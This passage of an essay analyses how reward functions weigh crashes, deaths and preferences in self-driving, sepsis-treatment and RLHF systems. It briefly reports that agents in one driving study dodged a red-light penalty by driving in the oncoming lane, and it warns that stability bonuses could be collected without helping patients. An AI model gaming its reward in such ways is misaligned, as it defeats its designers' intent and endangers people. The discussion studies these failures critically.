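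For the human figures, they used police-reported collisions among American drivers of different ages. Drivers aged 50 to 60 go furthest between collisions, and those aged 16 and 17 go the shortest distance, roughly 75,000 km when sober. To estimate how far 16- and 17-year-olds go when drunk, they multiplied the crash risk by 37, a figure from research on drivers with at least 0.08% alcohol in their blood. This gives roughly 2,000 km per collision. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers and still be acceptable under LeTS-Drive's reward function, the strictest of the nine.

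The comparison is rough. Police reports miss minor bumps, and the human figures include long stretches of easy road, while the two strictest reward functions were for a difficult junction and a crowded street. These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 2,000. One of the seven reward functions that ranked the crash above staying parked was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Without it, six of the remaining eight failed the simpler comparison.

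### Why designers keep the penalty small

A car that is just starting to learn crashes on most of its trips, say 90%. If a crash counts −10 million, the average return per trip is about −9 million, so the car does best by staying parked and never gets the practice it needs to improve. If a crash counts −1, the average return is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, which is just enough to keep it driving.

Self-driving cars sometimes learn to stand still. *DriveMind* (2025) describes agents that received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and ended up barely moving. These agents had nothing to gain from driving, so standing still was the best policy. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a case closer to what designers fear, in which a car learned not to drive on many routes even though driving well would have earned more. But the car was collecting rewards for being in the right position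 and facing the right way, so a severe crash penalty was not the main cause.

Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty needed to keep a learner driving depends on how well it drives, even though a crash is equally bad at any skill level. A penalty that suits a beginner will be too lenient once the car has improved. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty, as a temporary form of reward shaping, and raising it to its true value during training. They leave it to later research to show that this works in practice.

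Rare crashes also make the average return hard to estimate, and better driving makes this harder because crashes become rarer. Suppose a crash counts −9,999,990 and the risk per trip is exactly one in a million, so that the true average return is 0. A sample of 100,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no crash, which gives an average of 10. One crash in the sample gives an average of −90. To learn that driving and staying parked are equally good, the car needs many millions of trips or a simulator that produces dangerous situations more often than real roads do.

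The learning algorithm can also undo or weaken a penalty that the designer got right. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the example of a reward function with −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, as DeepMind did for Atari games, would raise the acceptable crash risk from about one in a million to one in two. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, discounting would reduce the weight of a crash 23 seconds away to a tenth, while the next few metres of progress would count almost fully.

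### Who decides what risk is acceptable

A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian who had nothing to gain from the trip, whereas in the standard gamble the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. Knox and colleagues list many other parties with an interest in how a car drives, including passengers, cyclists, residents, manufacturers, taxi companies and regulators, and they note that the right balance between these interests may differ by region. They found no research on how to measure whether a reward function fits them all.

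Official standards don't supply a number either. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF, two safety standards for vehicles, defines safety in a way that a reward function could use. American states license 16-year-olds but forbid drunk driving, so Knox and colleagues treat the crash rates of 16-year-old drivers and drunk drivers as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts. But people may tolerate teenagers' mistakes because everyone has to learn to drive, which is not a reason to tolerate the same crash rate in a company's whole fleet.

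Researchers often let whoever designs the benchmark decide how bad a crash must be. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that the CARLA benchmark deducts nearly as much for running a red light as for hitting another vehicle. Another benchmark, nuPlan, ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can improve the score.

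### A death and a late arrival

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money, which would at least force the designer to state how bad each result is. Governments already do this for deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million. That figure is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks, not on what they would accept in exchange for dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $11.6 million to prevent one death on average.

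On this scale, a trip worth $20 to the passenger justifies a risk of death of up to one in 580,000, if nothing else is at stake. The calculation is the same whether the passenger or a pedestrian would die. It also treats 580,000 such trips as exactly making up for one death, whether each trip carries a small risk of that death or the death is certain from the start. Many people would accept the small risks but would not agree to kill someone for 580,000 taxi rides.

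A car designed on the principle that no number of punctual arrivals can make up for a death would never set out, like the delivery robot that put pedestrians' safety first. A more plausible view is that a small risk can be fair even though the benefits would not make up for a death. Almost everyone uses roads, so people exposed to the risk usually share in the benefits of traffic. But a penalty for each crash can't reflect this judgement about how risks are distributed, because the penalty is the same whoever bears the risk.

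A single penalty for all collisions is also too crude, since scraping a parked car is not as bad as hitting a cyclist. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) assigns −10 for hitting a vehicle, −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and +25 for success. If staying parked earns 0, a trip has positive expected reward whenever the risk of hitting a pedestrian is below 62.5%. The rewards are in the right order, but the gaps between them are far too small to ensure safe driving without other safeguards.

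### Driving research since the audit

The reward functions in the audit date from 2017 to 2020. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on newer reward functions, but some recent papers give enough detail to do the calculation. Much of this work uses self-play, in which many copies of the same agent drive around each other in a simulator. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, give 1 for reaching the goal. In their "careful-driver" setting, a collision subtracts 3 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints and subtract at most 1 plus a tenth of the speed for a collision. Jaeger and colleagues give up to 100, in proportion to how much of the route the car completes. A collision ends the run and also subtracts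 1.

The table uses a speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and leaves out small rewards for things like comfort and staying in lane.

| Reward function | Arrive | Stay parked | Crash halfway | Highest acceptable crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 49 | any |
| Sisask and colleagues | 2 | 0 | −1 | 67% |
| Rowe and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −4 | 20% |

By this test, the newer reward functions are about as lenient as the older ones. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small enough that a beginner would not lose points overall by starting to drive, and they relied mainly on the loss of points for the rest of the route to discourage crashes. That loss shrinks as the car approaches its destination, so a crash after 99% of the route loses the car only 2 points out of 100.

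Leniency has a different purpose in self-play, where the simulated traffic should include bad drivers. Sisask and colleagues draw each agent's penalty at random, so that some agents avoid collisions above all else and others largely ignore them. For testing, they set the penalties to the highest values used in training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) instead trains two agents with fixed collision weights of 0.5 and 3.

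A lenient reward function doesn't always produce a dangerous driver. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple also drew their agents' reward weights at random, yet their trained policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. The audit's test compares driving with not driving, but a car on the road more often chooses between going now and going a little later. In Rowe and colleagues' setup, discounting makes arriving three seconds later worth about 1% less. Since a crash is 5 points worse than arriving, the car should wait three seconds to avoid any crash risk above about 0.2%. If waiting removes nearly all the risk, a well-trained car will wait, even though it would accept a 20% risk rather than stay parked all day.

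That is still a poor standard for real roads, where nobody should take a one-in-500 risk of a crash to save three seconds. The low penalty matters most when every way of driving is dangerous, such as on an icy road, and the car should not set out, just as human drivers sometimes stay at home in severe weather. A car trained in a simulator where it can nearly always arrive safely may have an excellent record there and still set out in these conditions.

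Some designers now penalise standing still, which makes the car accept more risk. If staying parked scored −10 in the example with returns of 10 and −50, the highest acceptable risk would double from one in six to one in three. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a base penalty of 5 for collisions and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) deducts 50 for a collision and also penalises a car that stays below 1 km/h for more than ten seconds. Other designs make the car accept less risk. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions small bonuses for every step without a collision, which a parked car could also earn.

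Another approach is to penalise danger before a crash happens, so that the car gets more frequent feedback. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), adding such penalties reduced the collision rate in one simulated traffic setting from 42.5% to 35.5%. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to help compute the reward. Its collision rate was 19%, compared with 77% for an earlier method. Even 19% is far too high for real roads.

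Even a large penalty will not work if the wrong event triggers it. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the cars' own lane. They inspected 110 red-light violations in the CARLA benchmark and found that in about 16% the car had avoided the line by driving in the oncoming lane.

PlusAI (2026), a company that develops self-driving trucks, supplements the reward with a separate safety layer. Its learned planner proposes several paths, and the safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one. This can block a dangerous path even if the reward function undervalues safety. But no path through traffic is free of risk, so the engineers still have to decide how likely a collision must be before the safety layer rejects a path.

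## Reward functions for intensive care: survival, organ function and time

Researchers can't let a program that recommends drug doses experiment on critically ill patients, so they train it on hospital records of what doctors did and what happened next. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They developed it for sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but their doses vary widely.

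The researchers trained the system on most of a set of 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital. They divided each record into four-hour steps, covering at most 72 hours, and described the patient at each step by 48 variables. A clustering method sorted these descriptions into 750 states. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each action led from one state to another. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the system would recommend only doses that doctors gave fairly often.

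The reward was 100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, −100 if the patient had died, and 0 at every other step. The discount factor was 0.99.

### When only survival counts

Suppose first that there is no discounting, and that survival earns *R* and death −*R*. If a policy gives a patient a probability *p* of surviving, then

expected return = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × (−*R*) = *R* × (2*p* − 1)

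For any positive *R*, this goes up when *p* goes up. Rewards of 1, 15 or 100 therefore lead to the same best policy, the one with the highest chance of survival. With only two outcomes, the designer can choose the zero and the unit freely, and there is no third outcome to misplace between them. (The size of *R* can still affect how well a learning algorithm works, as it did in Hungry-Thirsty.)

Jeter and colleagues, who criticised the AI Clinician, stressed the short-term goal of preventing low blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, citing trials in which efforts to improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels worsened long-term survival. They wrote that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best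 treatment. They rewarded 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients".

Doctors watch blood pressure mainly as a proxy for what it may lead to. Engineers like proxies because they give feedback at every step, whereas the AI Clinician gets only one informative reward per patient. But Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, point out that the usual indicators in sepsis guidelines reflect short-term effects and do not necessarily track mortality.

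Designers who reward only survival still have to decide when to measure it. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, prefer to measure it at discharge from intensive care, arguing that an agent should be rewarded or penalised only for what it can control. A penalty for a death 60 days after discharge might teach it that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. However, if treatment has no effect on these later deaths, counting them makes learning noisier but doesn't change which policy is best. If treatment does affect them, a reward that ignores them leaves out part of the goal.

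### The price of organ failure

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*, added a second good to survival. Their system chooses a range for body temperature and a range for blood pressure every two hours during a patient's first 72 hours in intensive care. They trained and tested it on the records of 2,745 patients. The final reward is 50 if the patient is alive after 28 days and −50 if not. At earlier steps, the reward depends on the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, for a total between 0 and 24:

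reward for a step = −0.3 × (next score − current score)

The rewards for survival and death differ by 100, so raising the chance of survival by 0.3 percentage points adds 0.003 × 100 = 0.3 to the expected reward, which equals the penalty for one point on the organ-failure score.

Without discounting, the rewards for a whole stay add up to

−0.3 × (last score − first score)

because the scores in between cancel, like the potentials in Ng and colleagues' hints. A patient whose score goes from 6 to 12 and then to 4 earns the same 0.6 as one who goes from 6 to 5 to 4. Unlike those hints, this reward can change the best policy, because the last score stays in the total. The agent will sometimes give up some chance of survival to improve it.

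Suppose that treatment A saves 88% of patients and leaves them with an average final score of 7, while treatment B saves 87% and leaves them with an average of 3. A's advantage in survival is worth 1 and B's advantage in organ function is worth 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the agent chooses B, even though one more patient per 100 dies.

Whether that is right depends on why the score matters. If organ failure is bad in itself, for example because survivors may need dialysis, someone has to judge whether one point for each of 333 patients is as bad as one death. If the score matters only because it helps predict who will die, the final reward already covers those deaths, and the −0.3 counts them again. Zhang and colleagues state the figure without arguing for it. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) combine survival with changes in the SOFA score and in lactate, a substance that builds up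 in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. They likewise don't argue for their weights, and say only that clinicians set them.

The medDreamer reward for patients on a ventilator instead gives one bonus for each step at which oxygen saturation is between 94% and 98%, and another for each step at which mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80. These bonuses don't cancel, so the agent earns more the longer a patient stays in either range. Xu and colleagues warn in *MEDR* that such bonuses can lead an agent to keep a patient stable without making them better. P25's agent would similarly have stood at the water and collected 0.3 a step.

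### How much a later death counts

With a discount factor of 0.99, a death 50 steps away counts as 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, of a death now. Fifty steps take just over eight days in the AI Clinician but about four days in the brain-injury system, which uses shorter steps, so the same factor discounts twice as fast per day there.

Discounting can make the agent choose a treatment with a lower chance of survival. The table uses the AI Clinician's rewards of 100 and −100. For each of two patients, the agent chooses between a treatment that ends in survival or death after two steps and one that takes 18 steps.

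| Patient | Treatment | Chance of survival | Return without discounting | Return with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to live | fast | 85% | 70 | 68.6 |
| Likely to live | slow | 90% | 80 | 66.8 |
| Likely to die | fast | 30% | −40 | −39.2 |
| Likely to die | slow | 28% | −44 | −36.7 |

The discounting agent chooses the worse treatment for both patients. Discounting moves delayed rewards closer to zero, so the agent chooses the faster treatment for the first patient, where the expected reward is positive, and the slower one for the second, where it is negative. If survival earned 1 and death 0, the agent would choose the faster treatment for both. The position of zero on the reward scale affects the agent's choices only when it discounts.

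The AI Clinician's reward arrives at the end of a record of at most 18 steps, even if the patient dies weeks later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a death on day 80 therefore keeps at least 83% of its weight. If the reward arrived on the actual date of death, a death on day 90 would be 540 steps away and would keep less than half a percent. Komorowski and colleagues said that a factor of 0.99 puts nearly as much importance on late deaths as on early ones, but this is true only because the records are short.

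Zhang and colleagues say nearly the same about their discount factor of 0.99, although the final reward loses up to 30% of its weight over 36 steps. Discounting also changes how much organ failure counts relative to survival. If a patient's score rises by a point at the first step, the penalty is still 0.3, but the gap between survival and death at the last step shrinks from 100 to about 70, so the point is now equivalent to 0.43 percentage points in the probability of survival. Discounting also makes temporary organ failure matter, because the penalty for the early rise is larger than the reward for the later fall.

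### Reasons for and against discounting

Zhang and colleagues justify discounting by saying that later benefits are uncertain and that we sometimes prefer to get rewards sooner. The first reason is weak here, because expected return already weights each outcome by its probability. Discounting for uncertainty as well is right only if the model leaves out some risk, such as the chance that the run will end.

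The second reason is a claim about value, which Frank Ramsey rejected in 1928 in a study of how much a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and thought it came "merely from the weakness of the imagination", although he included a discount rate in some of his calculations. His objection seems especially strong for deaths, since a death on Thursday is no less bad than one on Monday merely because it comes later. The patient does gain three days of life, but a designer can reward those days directly. An AI Clinician that discounts a death 72 hours away by 17% in effect treats three days in intensive care as worth a sixth of the difference between death and a neutral outcome.

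The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960) showed in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* that a few simple postulates about utility over an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes. One of them is stationarity, which *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets out in symbols. If two programmes have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else forward doesn't change which programme is better. This resembles the memorylessness axiom for rewards. Another postulate is that a best and a worst programme exist.

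The additive case shows why this leads to discounting. A programme that gives 1 in every period forever has a finite total only if later periods count for less. Koopmans's proof does not assume that utilities add up. Anyone who accepts the postulates has to be impatient to some degree, but some may instead take the result as a reason to give up one of them.

The argument depends on the future being infinite. According to a discussion in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans found that some discount rates leave no utility function to maximise over an infinite horizon, but that this problem does not arise over a finite one. A record of 18 or 36 steps has a finite return with or without discounting, so Koopmans's finding doesn't justify a discount factor of 0.99 here.

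Discounting also helps with computation. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, notes that it guarantees that standard algorithms converge, but makes their estimates hard to interpret. Nanayakkara proposes replacing the discount factor with the patient's chance of surviving the current step:

value = (1 − chance of dying in this step) × average value of the next state

Discharge has a value of 1 and death a value of 0. If a patient has a 1% chance of dying in each of 50 steps, the value is again 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, which is now the probability of leaving intensive care alive. The method still converges as long as the chance of dying never falls below some fixed positive number.

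Nanayakkara tested this on 18,472 sepsis patients, of whom 1,828 died. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ordinary agent with rewards of 1 and −1 gave a median value above 0.75 to patients within 24 hours of death. The new values separated survivors from non-survivors much better, but they depend on a second model that estimates the risk of death. Nanayakkara does not claim that the resulting treatment is better.

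### Survival, physiology or the discharge summary

An earlier sensitivity analysis, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare*, found that changing the reward function, the length of a step or even the random seed could significantly change the sepsis treatment an agent learned. Two comparisons from 2026 examined the choice of reward more closely.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, took their reward from the discharge summaries that doctors write at the end of a stay. A language model used the summaries of 25,370 stays to score each stay from 1 to 5. Patients who died got a 1 if the death was rapid and might have been avoidable, and a 2 otherwise. Survivors got a 3 for severe unresolved complications, a 4 for partial recovery and a 5 for good recovery. Three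 clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model's scores matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched one another's.

The researchers then trained a network to give a higher total reward to whichever stay in each pair had the better score. They compared the resulting policy with policies trained on survival alone, on survival with SOFA and lactate, and on survival with NEWS2, a score based on vital signs. All four used the same learning algorithm and a discount factor of 0.99.

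Each policy maximised a different reward, so their returns could not be compared directly. Tan and colleagues instead measured how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse when the distance was greater. They adjusted for age, severity of illness and several other factors. For the policy based on summaries, an increase of one standard deviation in this distance was associated with odds of death about 1.6 times as high, nearly the same as for the survival-only policy. It was also associated with 0.84 fewer days alive without organ support in the first week, the largest such association among the policies. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

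The summaries therefore seem to contain information about recovery that a survival reward leaves out. But the scores are ordinal, and the training treats their steps as equal. The target gap in total reward grows by the same amount for each point of difference in score, so it is the same between an inevitable death and survival with severe complications as between partial and good recovery. The network can learn larger gaps than the targets, but the scores don't determine how large the gaps should be.

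The other comparison, by Xu and colleagues, covered sepsis (7,501 patients), mechanical ventilation (2,168) and dialysis (857). Their own method, medR, uses a language model to write a reward based on changes in the patient's physiology, with less weight on old measurements and a penalty for high doses. They compared policies trained on different rewards by scoring them all with a separate reward written by another language model.

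| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' actual treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Physiology only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR (written by GPT-4) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that survival alone is too noisy a signal, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. In dialysis, however, survival alone did almost as well as medR, and the uncertainty was much larger than the difference. The common measure for comparing policies is also a reward, in this case one chosen by a language model. If it mostly rewards good physiology, policies trained on physiology will score well on it whether or not more patients survive.

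The reported 77% improvement of medR over the doctors in sepsis is the rise from −54.5 to −12.4, divided by 54.5. That percentage depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Adding 100 to the final reward of every stay would leave the undiscounted ranking of policies unchanged but turn 77% into 93%.

The medR reward also shrinks over time, which Xu and colleagues say forces the agent to stabilise patients early. But the rewards for physiology cancel out, as the SOFA changes do, so their total depends only on the first and last states. Stabilising a patient early earns nothing extra unless it also shortens the stay, reduces the doses or improves the final state.

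### What past records can show

All the returns in that table are estimates, since no patient was treated under the new policy. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded stays in which the doctors did what the new policy recommends. For each step, it divides the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose by the probability that doctors would, then multiplies these ratios over the stay.

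Long stays provide very little usable data. If doctors gave the recommended dose half the time, independently at each step, they would follow all 18 recommendations in only one stay in 262,000. The AI Clinician's designers eased this problem by assuming that their policy would give a dose other than the recommended one 1% of the time, so that a disagreement greatly reduced a stay's weight without making it zero.

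They tested the system on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals and estimated a return of 84.5 for its policy, against 56.9 for the doctors. About 16.4% of these patients died in hospital, which gives an average return of 67 before discounting. If the stays lasted about 14 steps, the average in the training data, discounting reduces this to 58, close to the estimate for the doctors. By the same arithmetic, a return of 84.5 would require more than 98% of patients to survive. It is implausible that changing the doses of two kinds of drug could prevent more than nine in ten deaths.

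Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the doctors under this method. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for such a policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They said the same bias did not explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This answers the charge that the system favours leaving patients untreated, but its estimated performance could still rest on patients who were unusually likely to survive for other reasons. They also stressed that the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment and first needed testing with patients.

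The brain-injury study has a related problem. Zhang and colleagues estimated that their policy would raise survival from 81.1% to 88.0%. They took the expected returns, 27.1 for the doctors and 29.0 for the system, and looked up what share of past patients with each expected return had survived. But the rewards for survival and death differ by 100, or by at least 70 after discounting, so a gain of 1.9 in expected return can account for at most 2.7 percentage points of survival, unless organ function got worse. Past patients with higher expected returns probably differed in other ways, such as being less ill to begin with. The system also chooses a normal temperature and a mean blood pressure of 87.5 to 95 far more often than the doctors' patients had them. Patients may have these readings because they are recovering, so producing the same readings in another patient wouldn't necessarily make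 that patient recover.

Records can help find treatments worth testing and reject policies that doctors would consider absurd. Tan and colleagues adjusted for age and severity, which removes some of the bias, but they describe their results as associations, not effects of treatment. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) test policies on simulated patients instead, which lets them follow each policy's own choices to the end. But the simulator also learns from past records, so it can repeat their biases.

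### Differences between survivors

A better estimate of survival would still not measure how well survivors live. Nanayakkara observes that many of them return to hospital or die early, and that "not all survivors are the same". Suppose one treatment saves 80% of patients, all of whom recover well, and another saves 88%, but a quarter of its survivors need constant care for the rest of their lives. An agent rewarded only for survival chooses the second. So does an agent using Zhang and colleagues' reward without discounting, whatever happens to organ function, because even the full 24 points of the SOFA score are worth only 7.2 percentage points of survival, less than the 8-point difference between the treatments.

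A designer could replace the single reward for survival with utilities of health states, such as those from standard gambles. If good recovery has a utility of 0.9 and life with constant care has a utility of 0.2, the first treatment has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second 0.88 × (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.64, so the first is better. This approach requires records of how patients were living months later, which the data behind these systems largely lack. Tan and colleagues partly address this with scores that count new dependence on dialysis or a ventilator against a treatment, but a discharge summary can describe a patient's condition only up to the day they leave.

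Patients also disagree about how much treatment a chance of survival is worth. The AI Clinician's designers excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because decisions in those cases no longer aimed at survival. The exclusion was sensible for learning how to keep people alive, but it removed many of the cases in which patients, families or doctors had judged that something else mattered more than survival.

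## Reward models trained on human comparisons: strength of preference and sums across people

Tan and colleagues trained a network to give the better of two hospital stays the higher total reward. Companies that build chatbots use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads a prompt (a question or instruction) and two candidate answers, then says which answer is better. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict these choices. The language model then learns to write answers that get high scores.

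The usual formula for the predictions is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt,

*P*(*y* beats *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*)))

Two answers with equal scores are each preferred half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 3 is preferred 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If people prefer *y* to *z* with probability *p*, the best-fitting lead for *y* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

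In the second stage, the language model maximises its average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt makes no difference, because each prompt gets one answer. Only the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt matter, and they can be inferred only from how reliably people choose one answer over the other.

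### A misspelling and a medical error

Suppose that 99% of people prefer an answer to the same answer with an obvious misspelling, and 99% prefer accurate medical advice to advice that could kill someone. The gap in reward is then ln 99, or about 4.6, for both pairs. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this comparison in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to argue that how often people choose an answer is a poor guide to how much better it is. They add that most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, so nobody observes the 99%. The network has to estimate it from similar pairs.

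This matters because training doesn't improve every answer at once. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 examples through a training run, the model did worse on 27% of them at the end than at the start. In their illustration with three prompts, model A corrects a critical medical error on one, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling or style on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A has the larger total improvement, 100 compared with 0.4.

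They also prove that no training method can reliably avoid such mistakes if it has only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to one prompt and model 2 gives the better answer to another. Two developers agree about which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only the comparisons must pick the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them. The proof covers both RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

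Standard gambles between answers to one prompt would not help, because the two developers could agree about all of those too. Each prompt would then have its own interval scale, but the scales would have no common unit. The proof does not rule out asking people to compare improvements across prompts, for example whether they would rather correct the medical error or both of the minor faults.

### Paying for a better answer

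Whitfill and Slocum tried using money as a common unit for strength of preference. They hired five labelers, some undergraduates and some experienced freelancers, who made more than 25,000 judgements on answers from two public datasets. For each pair, the labeler picked the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. This took roughly 6–10% longer than only picking the better answer. In one pair, a labeler would pay up to 6.34 to get a proper list of data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. In another, the stated maximum was 0.13 for the better of two acceptable explanations of "nuclear family".

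The researchers then changed DPO so that the gap between two answers had to match the stated amount, not just have the right sign. On pairs held back from training, the new method predicted the amounts with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than ordinary DPO's. A model trained on amounts should predict them better, so this result shows only that the labelers' figures follow a pattern that the choices alone don't contain, not that the figures measure importance correctly.

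A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred as a whole. The new method favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the new one was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. (Both could be right when the labeler liked the models equally.) This is good evidence that stated amounts help with trade-offs between prompts, at least as the same labelers see them.

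Whitfill and Slocum also trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, with each method.

| Measure | DPO | With stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the labeler's preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the answers differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where they differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

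The new method lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as its designers intended. On tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, the two models scored within half a percentage point of each other. But 51% is barely above chance, and the size of the benefit is uncertain. The new method's score in the first row ranged from 34% to 65% depending on the strength of the penalty for drifting. Its score weighted by amount was higher than DPO's at all three strengths the researchers tried.

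### What a dollar measures

The method assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that a dollar is worth the same to a person however many they have already spent. This is reasonable for small sums. But suppose that utility is logarithmic in wealth, as Bernoulli proposed, and that a labeler has $1,000. An improvement for which the labeler would pay $5 is then worth 0.005 units of utility, and one for which they would pay $500 is worth 0.69, which is 138 times as much instead of 100 times. The labeler also can't offer more than $1,000, however important the improvement. Willingness to pay therefore understates the gravest errors most, although the method was meant to make them stand out.

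Labelers also put a price on getting the better answer themselves, while the harm from bad medical advice falls on whoever follows it. They named a sum but did not have to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly, but nobody has checked whether this holds for the chatbot answers in their data.

Dollars are even harder to compare between people. In *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting and Social Discounting*, Acland and Greenberg (2023) reviewed estimates of how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. They tentatively recommend an elasticity of 1.6, with lower and upper bounds of 1.2 and 2.0. At 1.6, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much (2^1.6) to someone with half the income. According to *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the British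 government's discounting rules have used an elasticity of 1, at which the extra dollar is worth twice as much to that person.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so that someone who names large sums counts no more than someone who names small ones. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but also any real difference in how much the labelers care. They justify it by pointing out that multiplying one person's utility by a constant doesn't change that person's preferences. But multiplying several people's utilities by different constants can change which option has the highest total.

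People who train reward models can reply that they are not adding up preferences, since they want to satisfy the developer's preference and use the labelers only to estimate it. But in a small test, labelers who judged the same pairs agreed only about 67% of the time. With that much disagreement, the choice of labelers and the weight each one gets will affect the result.

Other signals of preference strength don't involve money. *ResponseRank* (2025) learns how strong a preference is from clues such as how long a person took to choose. Because these clues are noisy and also affected by other factors, the method uses them only to rank comparisons within local groups.

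### Two mild preferences and one strong one

Two people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, by 0.1 each, and a third strongly prefers B, by 1. A majority vote selects A, but if the three numbers share a unit, adding them up favours B by 1 to 0.2.

Pooled comparisons can favour either answer, depending on how consistently people choose. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick the answer they prefer.

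| β | Each mild judge picks A | The third judge picks A | Share of all choices for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 44% |
| 10 | 73% | almost never | 49% |
| 20 | 88% | almost never | 59% |
| No errors | 100% | never | 67% |

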